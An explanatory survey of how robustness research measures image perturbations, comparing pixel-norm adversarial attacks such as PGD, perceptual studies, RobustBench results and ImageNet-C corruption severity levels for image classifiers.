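# Measures of image and data corruption: realism and ease of attack

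## Corruptions, attacks and measures of change: the basic terms

An image classifier is a model that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "golf ball" or "stop sign". Engineers usually test it on clean photographs that were not in its training data. In use, it also receives pictures altered by fog, a dirty lens or a hostile person. Research on robustness measures how often the classifier still returns the right label for such pictures. Every such test needs a rule, fixed in advance, for which changes count as small.

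A photograph of a golf ball might be altered in three ways. One copy has fog added. In another, the camera has turned slightly, so the picture moves one pixel to the left, losing one column and gaining a new one on the right. The last has faint noise from an optimisation program, which chose the change to each pixel to push the classifier towards a wrong answer. Which copy has changed least depends on the measure. Pixel by pixel, it is the noisy one, because the program can keep every change under a limit. Fog alters large areas, and even a slight shift can produce a large pixel difference, as Borji (2022) pointed out in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*. A viewer would notice the fog at once but probably miss the shift and the noise. Photographers often encounter fog and camera movement, but they would encounter optimised noise only if somebody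 made it.

*Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (Azulay and Weiss, 2018) reports that a fixed one-pixel shift, applied without searching for a harmful one, fooled the networks of that period about 30% of the time.

### Measures, budgets and threat models

Common corruptions are changes to an input that arise without an attacker, such as fog, camera movement, noise, blur, compression and typing errors. Optimised noise, by contrast, comes from an attacker. Testing a model against attackers requires stating what they may do, which in turn requires a perturbation measure, any rule that assigns a size to a change. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, write this measure as a function d(x, δ) of the original image x and the change δ. The size may therefore depend on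 the image as well as the change, and the measure need not be a metric in the mathematical sense.

A budget ε then fixes the perturbation set S(x), which contains every version of x whose change measures at most ε. The measure and the budget together make up the threat model. An adversarial example is a changed input within the threat model that keeps its true label but that the model misclassifies. If someone repaints the golf ball as an egg, the true label changes, so a classifier that outputs "egg" is correct and the image is not an adversarial example. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly under every change in the perturbation set, so an image counts as misclassified if even one of those changes causes an error.

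Most work measures the change to an image with pixel norms. The change is a list of numbers δᵢ, one for each colour channel of each pixel, and its ℓp norm is (Σ|δᵢ|^p)^(1/p). With p = 2 this is the Euclidean length, ℓ2. As p approaches infinity it becomes ℓ∞, the largest change to any single value. Changing two values by 3 and 4 gives an ℓ2 norm of 5 and an ℓ∞ norm of 4. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and a common limit on the ℓ∞ norm is 8, which papers also write as 8/255 or about 0.031.

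### Average case and worst case

Let L(θ, x, y) be the loss, a number that grows as a model with weights θ gives less probability to the correct label y. One can test the model on corruptions c drawn at random, or on the most harmful change in the perturbation set:

- average case: the expected value, over random c, of L(θ, c(x), y)
- worst case: the maximum, over all x + δ in S(x), of L(θ, x + δ, y)

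Corruption benchmarks such as ImageNet-C measure a model's average error, whereas an attack is a search for the change that causes the largest error. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, measured both the average and the worst case for the same kind of change. They took slightly different 224 × 224 pixel crops from 256 × 256 photographs, which imitates a small turn of the camera, and counted how often the predicted label stayed the same, whether or not it was correct. ResNet-50 is a standard convolutional network, while open-CLIP and DINOv2 were trained on very large image collections.

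| Label unchanged (%) | Random shift, size 1 | Worst shift, size 1 | Random shift, size 9 | Worst shift, size 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 94.50 | 86.45 | 91.60 | 69.78 |
| open-CLIP | 94.44 | 85.37 | 90.54 | 65.25 |
| DINOv2 | 97.60 | 93.45 | 95.87 | 84.16 |

On the random test, going from one pixel to nine costs ResNet-50 about three points. An adversary who may pick the shift gains almost seventeen. The gap has not closed since: Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, report a small vision transformer, XCiT-Nano, with 70.4% accuracy on clean images. It kept its answer for 83.7% of images after a random shift, but it classified only 50.9% correctly under the worst shift of up to six pixels in each direction. (In this experiment the pixels that left on one side came back on the other, which no camera does. The same paper also tests crops that imitate camera movement.)

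Both scores are needed. The average over realistic conditions is close to what an operator wants to know about weather, but it can be badly misleading when an attacker is deliberately trying to cause errors.

### Projected gradient descent

Six pixels in each direction make a grid of 13 × 13, or 169 shifts, and a computer can try them all. Noise leaves no such option. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures in ten classes, contains 3,072 values, and under an ℓ∞ budget of 8 each of them may take up to 17 settings. Attackers therefore follow the slope of the loss. The usual method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put at the centre of robustness research:

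1. Start from the original image or from a random point in the perturbation set.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, that is, how much the loss would rise or fall if each value rose a little.
3. Take a step of size α uphill. Under ℓ∞ the attack uses only the sign of the gradient, so every value with a nonzero gradient moves up or down by α.
4. Project: if the change now exceeds the budget, replace it with the nearest one within it.
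5. Go back to step 2 until the allotted steps run out.

The update is x′ ← Π(x′ + α · sign ∇L(θ, x′, y)), where the gradient is taken at the current image x′ and Π is the projection.

Projection is simple arithmetic for both norms. Under ℓ∞ with a budget of 8, a pixel whose original value is 100 may lie anywhere from 92 to 108. If it is at 107 and a step of 6 moves it to 113, the projection clips it to 108 without changing any other pixel. Under ℓ2 with a radius of 2.5, the change (3, 4) has length 5, which is twice the limit, so the projection halves it to (1.5, 2) and keeps its direction.

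The loss surface has many separate peaks, so the climb could easily stop at a low one. Mądry and colleagues checked this by restarting the attack from 100,000 random points around single images. The runs ended in different places but at very similar losses, with no outliers. They conjectured from this that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. Their evidence is limited to the networks they tried, and they did not claim to have ruled out a rare, much higher peak.

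Developers can also use the same loop as a defence. In adversarial training, they run PGD on each batch of training images, update the weights on the results, and repeat with fresh attacks on the next batch. Formally, this minimises over θ the average worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues trained a network this way on CIFAR-10, using seven steps of size 2 inside a budget of 8. It reached 45.8% accuracy against a 20-step attack, but its accuracy on clean images was 87.3%, down from 95.2% with ordinary training.

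### What makes a measure efficiently attackable

PGD works when three conditions hold. First, the gradients must be usable, meaning that small changes to the input alter the loss in a way that points towards worse inputs. Second, the projection must take little compute, since the attack repeats it at every step. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its members stays inside it. Convexity helps with projection because a closed convex set has exactly one nearest point to project to. The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ sets are convex and have exact projection formulas. The shifted copies of a photograph do not form a convex set, because the average of two copies is a double exposure rather than another shifted copy. Third, the attack must be strong enough that its failure is evidence of the model's robustness.

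This last condition has caused the most trouble. Nobody can check every change in a large perturbation set, so researchers run an attack and count each image on which it fails as robust. The resulting score is an upper bound on robust accuracy. With the same weights throughout, Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network scored 56.1% against a one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty.

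The error was far larger for other models. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which combines two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, an attack that looks for the smallest successful change, and a random search that needs no gradients. AutoAttack was run on 49 published models without random components. Robust accuracy was lower than the published figure for all but one of them, and more than ten points lower for 13. One CIFAR-10 model's robust accuracy fell from 66.9% to 26.93%.

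Rounding is one reason PGD can miss so many successful attacks. Multiplying all of a classifier's internal scores by a large constant doesn't change its labels, but it pushes the probabilities so close to 1 that the computed gradient of the usual loss becomes zero, which leaves PGD with no slope to follow. Croce and Hein found a model that classified 79.67% of images correctly under their PGD variant with this loss, but 40.22% under the full ensemble of attacks. Dividing the scores by a constant before the attack was enough to make PGD's estimate much more accurate.

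Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, had already shown how common such effects were. Of nine defences accepted by a leading conference that year, seven depended on gradients that were missing, random or numerically useless. The researchers broke six of these completely and one partly. Where a defence cleaned the image with a step that had no gradient, for instance, they ran that step as normal but treated its output as equal to its input when computing the gradient.

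They also listed warning signs: a one-step attack that beats an iterative one, random guessing that succeeds where gradients fail, or an attack with an unlimited budget that sometimes fails. Passing these checks proves little. Athalye and colleagues warned that the list might not cover every case, and *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) criticised the habit of treating it as sufficient. The problem persists, and *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) describes AttackBench, a public ranking of attack programs, arguing that flawed attacks can invalidate the robustness claims based on them.

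If a new measure has poor gradients or only an approximate projection, models will tend to score well under it whether or not they are robust. Comparing robust accuracy across two measures makes sense only if the attacks are about equally good.

### Three senses of "realistic"

Calling a change realistic can mean that viewers do not notice it. This is measured by perceptibility, the share of viewers who can tell the changed picture from the original. It can also mean that the change is label-preserving, so people would still name the same object, or that the change occurs in practice, whether through weather, cameras and typing errors or through real attackers.

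A one-pixel camera shift is realistic in every sense, because it occurs in practice, goes unnoticed and preserves the label. Optimised noise with a small budget also goes unnoticed and preserves the label, but cameras do not produce it. Thick fog occurs in practice, but everyone notices it, and if it completely hides a road sign, the label no longer applies. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes real attackers who illegally stream pay-per-view boxing matches and evade copyright detection by cropping the video or re-filming a television screen. The audience notices the change but does not care, because they can still watch the match. Viewers give the same label to pictures they cannot tell apart, so any change they cannot notice preserves the label, but many label-preserving changes are easy to notice.

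A pixel budget cannot allow every change that preserves an image's content and also exclude every change that destroys it. Muthukumar and colleagues applied noise, motion blur and a change of colour saturation to a photograph of a rose hip, each with an ℓ∞ size of 240 out of 255, and the fruit was still recognisable. A budget that allows these changes also lets an attacker turn any photograph into a uniform grey square, which Mądry and colleagues noted is possible when every pixel can move by more than half the range. A budget small enough to prevent this would exclude all three changes. Mądry and colleagues treated ℓ∞ as a starting point and left fuller notions of perceptual similarity to future work. Studies with human viewers have since tested how far pixel norms fall short of measuring that similarity.

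Safety researchers objected early to the focus on tiny perturbations. Gilmer and colleagues argued that defences against them mostly addressed games with no matching security problem. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a research agenda from Berkeley, Google and OpenAI, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) granted that simplified problems help progress but urged the field not to dwell on small ℓp changes. They wanted tests with perceptible attacks and with attacks whose form the defender doesn't know in advance. For example, malware doesn't need to resemble a harmless program as long as it evades the detector, and someone who wants to get an image past a copyright filter can rotate it. They also discussed rare accidental cases, such as stop signs that are tilted, half hidden or shown on an LED panel, and suggested that building systems to withstand worst-case attacks might also help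 them handle such cases.

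## Pixel norms: easy to attack, poor match to human judgement

Most attacks on image classifiers limit the change with a pixel norm. Ian Goodfellow and his co-authors gave an early argument for ℓ∞ in 2014, based on digital cameras. A camera rounds brightness to one of 256 levels, so it cannot record a change much smaller than one level. The usual limit for attacks is eight levels, well above the rounding step. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) called the choice of ℓ∞ "reasonable but arbitrary", because what a person sees also depends on how many pixels change.

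### Why pixel norms became standard

Pixel norms make attacks easy to compute. Suppose the gradient for two pixel values is (3, −4), so the loss rises if the first value goes up or the second goes down. With an ℓ∞ budget of 1, the best small change is (1, −1), which raises the loss by about 3 + 4 = 7. With an ℓ2 budget of 1, the best change points along the gradient, at (0.6, −0.8), and raises the loss by about 1.8 + 3.2 = 5. Each step takes one line of code, and so does each projection back into these convex sets. Pixel norms also don't depend on the task, as Muthukumar and colleagues pointed out. The same formula works for photographs of fruit and for X-rays, and it doesn't require human ratings.

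Researchers also used pixel norms out of habit. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) surveyed 32 papers, 27 of which used pixel norms in their attacks. Half of the 27 used them because earlier papers had, a fifth assumed without evidence that the norms matched human perception, and the rest gave no justification.

A fixed norm and budget also let researchers compare defences. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, runs the AutoAttack ensemble on every model under the same limits. For CIFAR-10 these are 8/255 in ℓ∞ or 0.5 in ℓ2, with pixel values scaled to between 0 and 1. When RobustBench began in 2020, its founders wrote that it was still unclear which defences worked, despite more than 2,000 papers on robustness. They started with pixel norms because researchers had studied them most, and planned to add other perturbation sets.

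The maintainers lower a model's score when someone finds a better attack on it. One network scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, but only 64.20% once the evaluation included adversarial examples made for the older model it builds on.

### Progress on RobustBench

As of April 2026, the best model on the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ leaderboard classified 93.68% of clean images correctly and 73.71% under attack. It comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), and its training used 300 million synthetic images. An ordinary network on the same list gets 94.78% of clean images right and none under attack. These entries each led the list when they appeared:

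| Publication | Robust accuracy (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2018 | 44.04 | 87.14 |
| NeurIPS 2019 | 59.53 | 89.69 |
| October 2020 | 65.87 | 91.10 |
| March 2021 | 66.56 | 92.23 |
| ICML 2023 | 70.69 | 93.25 |
| ICML 2024 | 73.71 | 93.68 |

Muthukumar and colleagues wrote in February 2025 that progress on RobustBench had plateaued in recent years, and that more data, larger models and more computing power might not close the gap. The table partly supports this. The record rose by almost 22 points between the 2018 entry and October 2020, but by less than 8 points after that. The April 2026 list had no entries from 2025 or 2026.

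Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) reported 74.97% under the same attack and budget in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, but this is their own figure, and their model was not on the April 2026 leaderboard. A smaller version, trained for 2,000 rounds, scored 71.31%, barely above the 71.07% of the best earlier model in their comparison. Both used 50 million synthetic images. The rest of the gain came from a larger model and five times as many rounds. The synthetic images were still essential. In shorter runs, the smaller model scored 56.85% against a 40-step PGD attack without them, and 73.77% when they made up nine in ten training images. Progress has slowed a great deal, but it had not quite stopped when Muthukumar and colleagues wrote.

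Making models robust also lowers their accuracy on clean images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared RobustBench's models with undefended networks of the same or a similar design. The average gap in clean accuracy was 7.59 points for CIFAR-10 models defended against ℓ∞ attacks, 8.52 points on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and 17.47 points on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten. For the ten CIFAR-100 models compared with an undefended network of exactly the same design, the gap was 13.96 points. The comparison is rough because the undefended networks came from several sources with different training methods. Robust accuracy is also much lower on CIFAR-100, where the leading model on RobustBench reaches 42.66%.

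An operator who accepts this trade-off gets protection against changes inside the pixel budget. That protection is useful to the extent that the budget matches the changes people ignore.

### What viewers notice

Sen and colleagues tested whether any pixel norm matches human perception. They showed 68 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, each 299 × 299 pixels. Each press of an arrow key changed the photograph a little more, and the workers stopped when they could just see a difference. They could also step back to the original.

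The researchers tested ten kinds of change on each photograph. Eight altered a chosen set of pixel values by equal amounts, with the set ranging from a single value to all 268,203. The other two added noise produced by attacks on Inception V3, a standard image classifier. The researchers kept data only from the 42 participants who passed all four attention checks.

If a norm matched perception, every just-noticeable change to the same photograph would have the same size under that norm. The median sizes were far apart:

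- Under ℓ1, the sum of all changes, people noticed a change to 96 scattered pixels of the panda at 8,928. They noticed the noise from a one-step attack only at 1,068,581.
- Under ℓ2, PGD noise on the macaw became visible at about 1,049, and an equal change to every pixel at about 4,402.
- Under ℓ∞, people noticed a change to a square of 101 × 101 pixels on the cat at 12 levels, but a change to a rectangle of 8 × 12 pixels at 35.

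Sen and colleagues found a way to test all other values of p together. Changing s pixel values by a levels each gives an ℓp norm of a · s^(1/p). If any ℓp norm matched human perception, people would notice two changes to the same number of values at the same a. On the cat, people noticed changes to 288 values at 62 levels when the values were scattered over the picture, but at 37 when they were around the eyes. Colour mattered as well as position. On the panda, people noticed a change to the red channel of 288 pixels at 57.5 levels, but a change to all three channels of 96 pixels, which is also 288 values, at 31.

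In one case, changing more of the picture made the change harder to see. People noticed a change to a central square of the panda photograph at 6.5 levels on average, but noticed a change to every pixel only at 9.9. The second change is larger under every norm with p above zero. The researchers suspected that the square's edges stood out against the black and white fur.

They also rejected earth mover's distance, which measures how much brightness must move between levels and how far, and structural similarity, which compares local brightness, contrast and structure. A distance computed from Inception V3's last hidden layer did even worse. On the macaw, its median was 1.8 for barely visible red dots and 13.6 for barely visible PGD noise. PGD had optimized that noise to mislead Inception V3, so a large distance inside the same network is unsurprising.

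The ℓ3 norm varied least across the just-noticeable images, though it still varied a lot. This only weakly supports using it, because the study covered three photographs and included no rotation, blur or fog. The evidence against the usual norms is stronger, because the medians differed by a factor of about three under ℓ∞ and about 120 under ℓ1. These differences are larger than the trivial ones that can lead a statistical test to reject exact equality.

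### Harmless changes with large norms

Pixel norms can measure a harmless change, such as a small rotation, as large. If the rotation moves a sharp edge between black and white by one pixel, the values along the edge jump from 0 to 1, the largest possible change under ℓ∞. The object still looks the same, only slightly moved.

In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) measured two images, a dog and a horse, that other researchers had slightly shifted and rotated. A classifier labelled the altered dog a cat and the altered horse a truck, while people could still recognise both animals. At least 3,010 of the 3,072 values in each image had changed. The ℓ2 distance was at least 15.83, about 32 times RobustBench's ℓ2 budget, and the ℓ∞ distance was at least 0.87, about 28 times its ℓ∞ budget.

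An attack that stays within those budgets therefore cannot produce such a rotation, and adversarial training with it will not prepare a model for one. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) notes that models hardened against ℓ∞ changes remain vulnerable to small rotations and shifts. Raising the ℓ∞ budget to 0.87 would allow these rotations and shifts, but it would also let an attacker turn any photograph grey.

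### Small norms that change the label

Pixel norms can also make the opposite error, giving a small size to an edit that turns one object into another. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) gives an example from MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits. A 3 and a 7 in the collection differ in only 63 of the 784 pixels, and the distance between them is 35.0 in ℓ1 and 4.86 in ℓ2.

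By contrast, noise that changes every pixel of the 3 by 0.25 leaves the digit readable. Yet this noise has an ℓ0 norm (the number of changed pixels) of 784, an ℓ1 norm of 196 and an ℓ2 norm of 7. By all three measures, the 3 is closer to the digit 7 than to its own noisy copy. Only ℓ∞ ranks the noisy copy as closer, at 0.25 compared with 1.0 for the 7. Goodfellow used an example of this kind to argue against ℓ2, but noted that ℓ0 and ℓ1 can do better in other cases.

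Sharif and colleagues asked whether someone could produce such edits on purpose. They had 399 people in the United States each label 25 small images, choosing from ten categories. One group saw unaltered images, a second saw images altered to fool one of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained classifiers, and a third saw images altered by about the same amount to fool people as well.

| Norm and size of change | Unaltered (%) | Altered to fool the model (%) | Altered to fool people too (%) |
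|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0, 4–5% of pixels, MNIST | 95 | 97 | 3 |
| ℓ2 of 6, CIFAR-10 | 93 | 89 | 57 |
| ℓ∞ of 0.1, CIFAR-10 | 91 | 79 | 36 |

*Share of labels that participants got right, from Sharif and colleagues.*

For the digits, a member of the team edited each image by hand in a photo editor while watching the classifier's output. The edits changed about 35 pixels on average, and most participants gave the wrong label to every one of the 75 digits. They rated their certainty at 4.19 out of 5, so the edits had turned the digits into other digits.

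For CIFAR-10, the researchers steered a gradient attack towards images with low structural similarity to the original. Participants rated their certainty at about 3 for these images, compared with more than 4 for unaltered ones. Many of the altered images had probably become hard to recognise without coming to look like something else.

The CIFAR-10 budgets were also large. The ℓ2 budget of 6 is twelve times RobustBench's limit, and the ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 is about three times RobustBench's limit. Sharif and colleagues acknowledged that it might be impossible to fool people at lower thresholds. Their results show that a small pixel norm doesn't guarantee an unchanged label, but they don't show that RobustBench's budgets are too large.

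### Models that ignore changes they should notice

If an edit turns a 3 into a 7 and a classifier still answers "3", it has made an error that ordinary attacks never search for. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) called images that cause this error invariance-based adversarial examples. They found that training for robustness under a pixel norm could make these errors more common.

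Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) followed this up on MNIST in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They took an image of a digit, found a similar image of a different digit, and moved the first image's pixels towards the second within the budget. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.4, for example, is enough to draw a new stroke at 40% brightness and fade an old one from 100% to 60%. Human labellers then judged which digit the result showed.

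Some of the models the researchers tested had a certificate, a mathematical proof that no change within the budget alters the model's answer. They found changes within that budget that made people see a different digit. Because the proof still held, the model kept its original answer, which was now wrong.

A large enough budget must cause such errors. Goodfellow's examples include a 7 and a 9 that are 3.21 apart in ℓ2, so the image halfway between them is about 1.6 from each. With an ℓ2 budget of 1.61, a model that is robust on both digits would have to label the halfway image both "7" and "9", so perfect robust accuracy on this pair is impossible. Muthukumar and colleagues concluded more generally that perfect robust accuracy under a pixel norm may be neither achievable nor desirable.

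Attacks within RobustBench's budget may already change some images enough that their original labels no longer fit. The team behind the leading CIFAR-10 model showed human participants attacked images that had fooled it, and attributed part of the remaining error to images that no longer matched their labels. If this is right, a model that scored 100% would be giving wrong answers on some of the attacked images.

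### Random noise and the nearest error

Despite these problems, pixel norms are directly connected to one common corruption, Gaussian noise. This noise adds an independent random number to every pixel value, much as a camera sensor does in poor light. The error rate under Gaussian noise is related to the ℓ2 distance from the original image to the nearest misclassified one.

Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ, and the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat and lies at distance d from the image. Only the part of the noise that points straight towards the boundary matters. That part is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has. The model makes an error when this number exceeds d. If Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below z, the error rate μ is

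μ = Φ(−d/σ), which gives d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ).

With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the boundary is only 0.23 away, since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33. The noise is far longer, typically 0.1 × √3072, or about 5.5, on a CIFAR-10 image. Random noise of that length causes an error once in a hundred tries, while a change of just over 0.23 aimed straight at the boundary always causes one. If the boundary depends equally on all 3,072 values, the attacker has to move each value by only 0.23/√3072, or about 0.004, which is roughly one brightness level out of 255.

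By the same formula, the error rate under this noise would have to fall from 1% to about three in ten million for the boundary to move out to RobustBench's ℓ2 pixel limit of 0.5.

In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019), Ford, Gilmer and colleagues used this relationship to argue that adversarial examples and errors under random noise have the same cause. On trained image classifiers, attacks found errors at distances close to those the flat-boundary formula predicts.

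Real boundaries are curved, but a theorem about Gaussian noise limits the distance to errors for a boundary of any shape. If the error rate μ under noise is below one half, at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ) of a misclassified image. In the example above, this distance is 0.23. A developer who wants errors to be further than this from typical noisy images must therefore also reduce the error rate under noise.

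### Small training budgets and common corruptions

The formula applies only to Gaussian noise, and researchers disagreed for some time about whether adversarial training helps with other corruptions. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, found that this depends on the budget. With budgets well below RobustBench's, adversarial training under pixel norms clearly improved average accuracy on corrupted images from CIFAR-10 and from 100 ImageNet classes. Smaller budgets also reduce accuracy on clean images less, so more of the benefit remains.

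Training on random Gaussian noise is a simpler alternative, but Kireev and colleagues found that a model can overfit to the one noise strength used in training and then do badly at others. Adversarial training avoids much of this problem because the attack searches for harmful changes throughout the budget.

The researchers then replaced the pixel norm with LPIPS, which measures the distance between a neural network's internal outputs for two images. Enforcing an LPIPS budget exactly is slow because the projection has no simple formula. Their relaxed version adds perturbations directly to the outputs of several layers and limits the size of each with an ℓ2 norm, which makes the projection fast again. This version improved on adversarial training with pixel norms. Combining it with data augmentation, which trains a model on randomly altered images, improved results further.

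An improvement on average can hide losses on particular corruptions. Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training helped with noise but reduced accuracy under fog and low contrast. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) attributed this pattern to how quickly a corruption varies across the image. Adversarial training makes a model rely less on fine detail and more on broad patterns of light and dark. This improved accuracy on corruptions that mainly affect fine detail, such as noise and many kinds of blur, but fog and low contrast disturb the broad patterns.

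Such corruptions are also far larger than the budgets used in training. Halving the contrast of a photograph changes a pixel by 50 levels if it was 100 levels brighter than the average. Training with an ℓ∞ budget of 8 or less does not include changes of that size.

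## Catalogues of common corruptions with fixed severity levels

An operator who worries about fog can test the model on foggy pictures instead of using pixel norms, but someone has to produce those pictures and decide how thick the fog should be. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) did this for 15 common corruptions. Its test set, ImageNet-C, became the best-known benchmark of its kind, and researchers have since applied its five severity levels to other tasks, such as finding objects in street scenes.

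### How ImageNet-C works

A program applies each corruption to the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet. The corruptions fall into four groups:

- **Noise:** Gaussian noise; shot noise, which comes from the discrete nature of light; and impulse noise, the coloured specks that bit errors can cause.
- **Blur:** defocus, frosted glass, camera motion, and the zoom blur of a camera moving quickly towards an object.
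- **Weather:** snow, frost, fog and brightness.
- **Digital:** contrast, pixelation, JPEG compression, and an elastic distortion that stretches or squeezes small regions.

Each of the 15 corruptions has five levels, which makes 75 test conditions. A level is a fixed group of program settings, such as the width of a blur or the variance of the noise. Some corruptions are also partly random; for example, each photograph gets a different fog pattern. The finished images are saved as JPEG files, so even the "Gaussian noise" images are lightly compressed.

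Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted to know how models handle unfamiliar corruptions, much as people handle a new Instagram filter, so they asked developers not to train on the 15 corruptions. They supplied four others, one for each group, for checks during development. They also released ImageNet-P, which contains sequences of slightly changed images, such as a photograph sliding sideways one pixel at a time. Models are scored on how often their label changes between frames.

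### Mean corruption error

Some corruptions cause far more errors than others, so a plain average would depend heavily on the hardest ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich divided each model's errors by those of AlexNet, an early convolutional network. If E(f, s, c) is the error rate of model f on corruption c at level s, the corruption error is

CE(f, c) = [E(f, 1, c) + … + E(f, 5, c)] / [E(AlexNet, 1, c) + … + E(AlexNet, 5, c)].

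The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 corruption errors, written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower scores are better.

Suppose model A gets 34, 44, 54, 64 and 74% of images wrong at the five levels of noise, which add up to 270. If AlexNet's errors add up to 450, model A's corruption error for noise is 270/450, or 60%. The table adds a second model and a second corruption to this invented example. Its error rates under corruption are averages over the five levels.

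| | Clean error (%) | Noise error (%) | Brightness error (%) | Plain average of the two (%) | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 40 | 90 | 50 | 70 | 100 | 100 |
| Model A | 30 | 54 | 40 | 47 | 70 | 74 |
| Model B | 20 | 72 | 25 | 48.5 | 65 | 77 |

Model B makes more errors than model A on average but has the better mCE. It halves AlexNet's errors under brightness, and because mCE divides a model's error on each corruption by AlexNet's, this counts as much as a much larger absolute reduction under noise.

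The last column subtracts each model's clean error before dividing, so it measures how much corruption raises a model's error above its clean level. For model A under noise, the result is (54 − 30)/(90 − 40), or 48%. Model A does better by this measure because model B's error starts lower and rises more under noise. Both rankings are valid, but they suit different purposes. An operator choosing a model for a foggy port would care about total errors there, while a researcher testing whether a training method makes models more robust would look at the increase in error.

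The two measures also gave different results for real models. From AlexNet to ResNet-50, clean error fell from 43.5% to 23.9% and mCE from 100 to 76.7, but the relative score hardly changed. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that most of the gain under corruption came from better general accuracy. The problem of separating robustness from general accuracy arose again in later comparisons with real photographs.

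### Severity as a perturbation measure

In ImageNet-C, the size of a change is its severity level. With a budget of 3, the perturbation set of a photograph contains the original and 45 altered copies, one at each of the first three levels for each of the 15 corruptions. An attacker can find the worst copy by running the model on all 45, without computing gradients.

However, an attacker can't search the catalogue by gradient. It defines no images between level 3 and level 4, so there is no gradient to follow from one to the other, and no path connects snow to JPEG compression. The measure also doesn't assign a size to a photograph with both light fog and slight blur, or to one taken in real fog. PGD needs a projection too, which a list of 75 conditions doesn't provide. An attacker can only work through the list, unless someone first replaces the levels with continuous settings that an optimiser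 can adjust.

Some researchers do report a worst case over the list. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), a pair of benchmarks for models that outline or locate objects, takes each model's lowest score across the corruptions at a given severity level. This is a milder test than robust accuracy. If fog causes errors on half the images and blur causes errors on the other half, the model's lowest score is 50%, but its robust accuracy is zero because every image has at least one corruption that causes an error.

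### Fog at level 3 and blur at level 3

A budget of 3 would be a meaningful limit if every corruption changed the image equally at level 3. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) checked this in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* by comparing corrupted images with their originals on three measures. The first is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a logarithmic score of pixel error in which a fall of 10 decibels means ten times the mean squared error. The others are LPIPS and structural similarity, with the latter subtracted from 1 so that larger numbers mean larger changes.

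| | PSNR (dB, lower = larger change) | 1 − structural similarity | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog, level 1 | 13.9 | 0.163 | 0.206 |
| Fog, level 3 | 12.3 | 0.193 | 0.311 |
| Fog, level 5 | 11.8 | 0.207 | 0.404 |
| Defocus blur, level 1 | 24.6 | 0.006 | 0.276 |
| Defocus blur, level 3 | 22.2 | 0.017 | 0.428 |
| Defocus blur, level 5 | 20.7 | 0.031 | 0.534 |

By pixel error, fog at level 3 is about ten times as large as blur at level 3, and even the lightest fog is larger than the strongest blur. By LPIPS, blur is larger than fog at every level. Becker and colleagues did not ask viewers, so we can't tell from their figures which corruption looks stronger. The figures do show that level 3 does not correspond to a fixed amount of corruption under any of the three measures.

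The levels of a single corruption can also be out of order. Elastic distortion changes images much less at level 3 than at level 2 by all three measures, with LPIPS falling from 0.511 to 0.207. Frost has a slightly smaller pixel error at level 4 than at level 3.

Becker and colleagues trace these mismatches to how designers choose the severity levels. ImageNet-C's designers picked program settings as a stress test, while designers of image-quality datasets space the levels so that each step looks like a similar loss of quality. Both kinds of dataset include a "Gaussian blur" with levels 1 to 5, but the same level can mean a different amount of blur. In tests with an object detector, ImageNet-C-style corruptions generally reduced performance more than the image-quality versions at the same nominal level.

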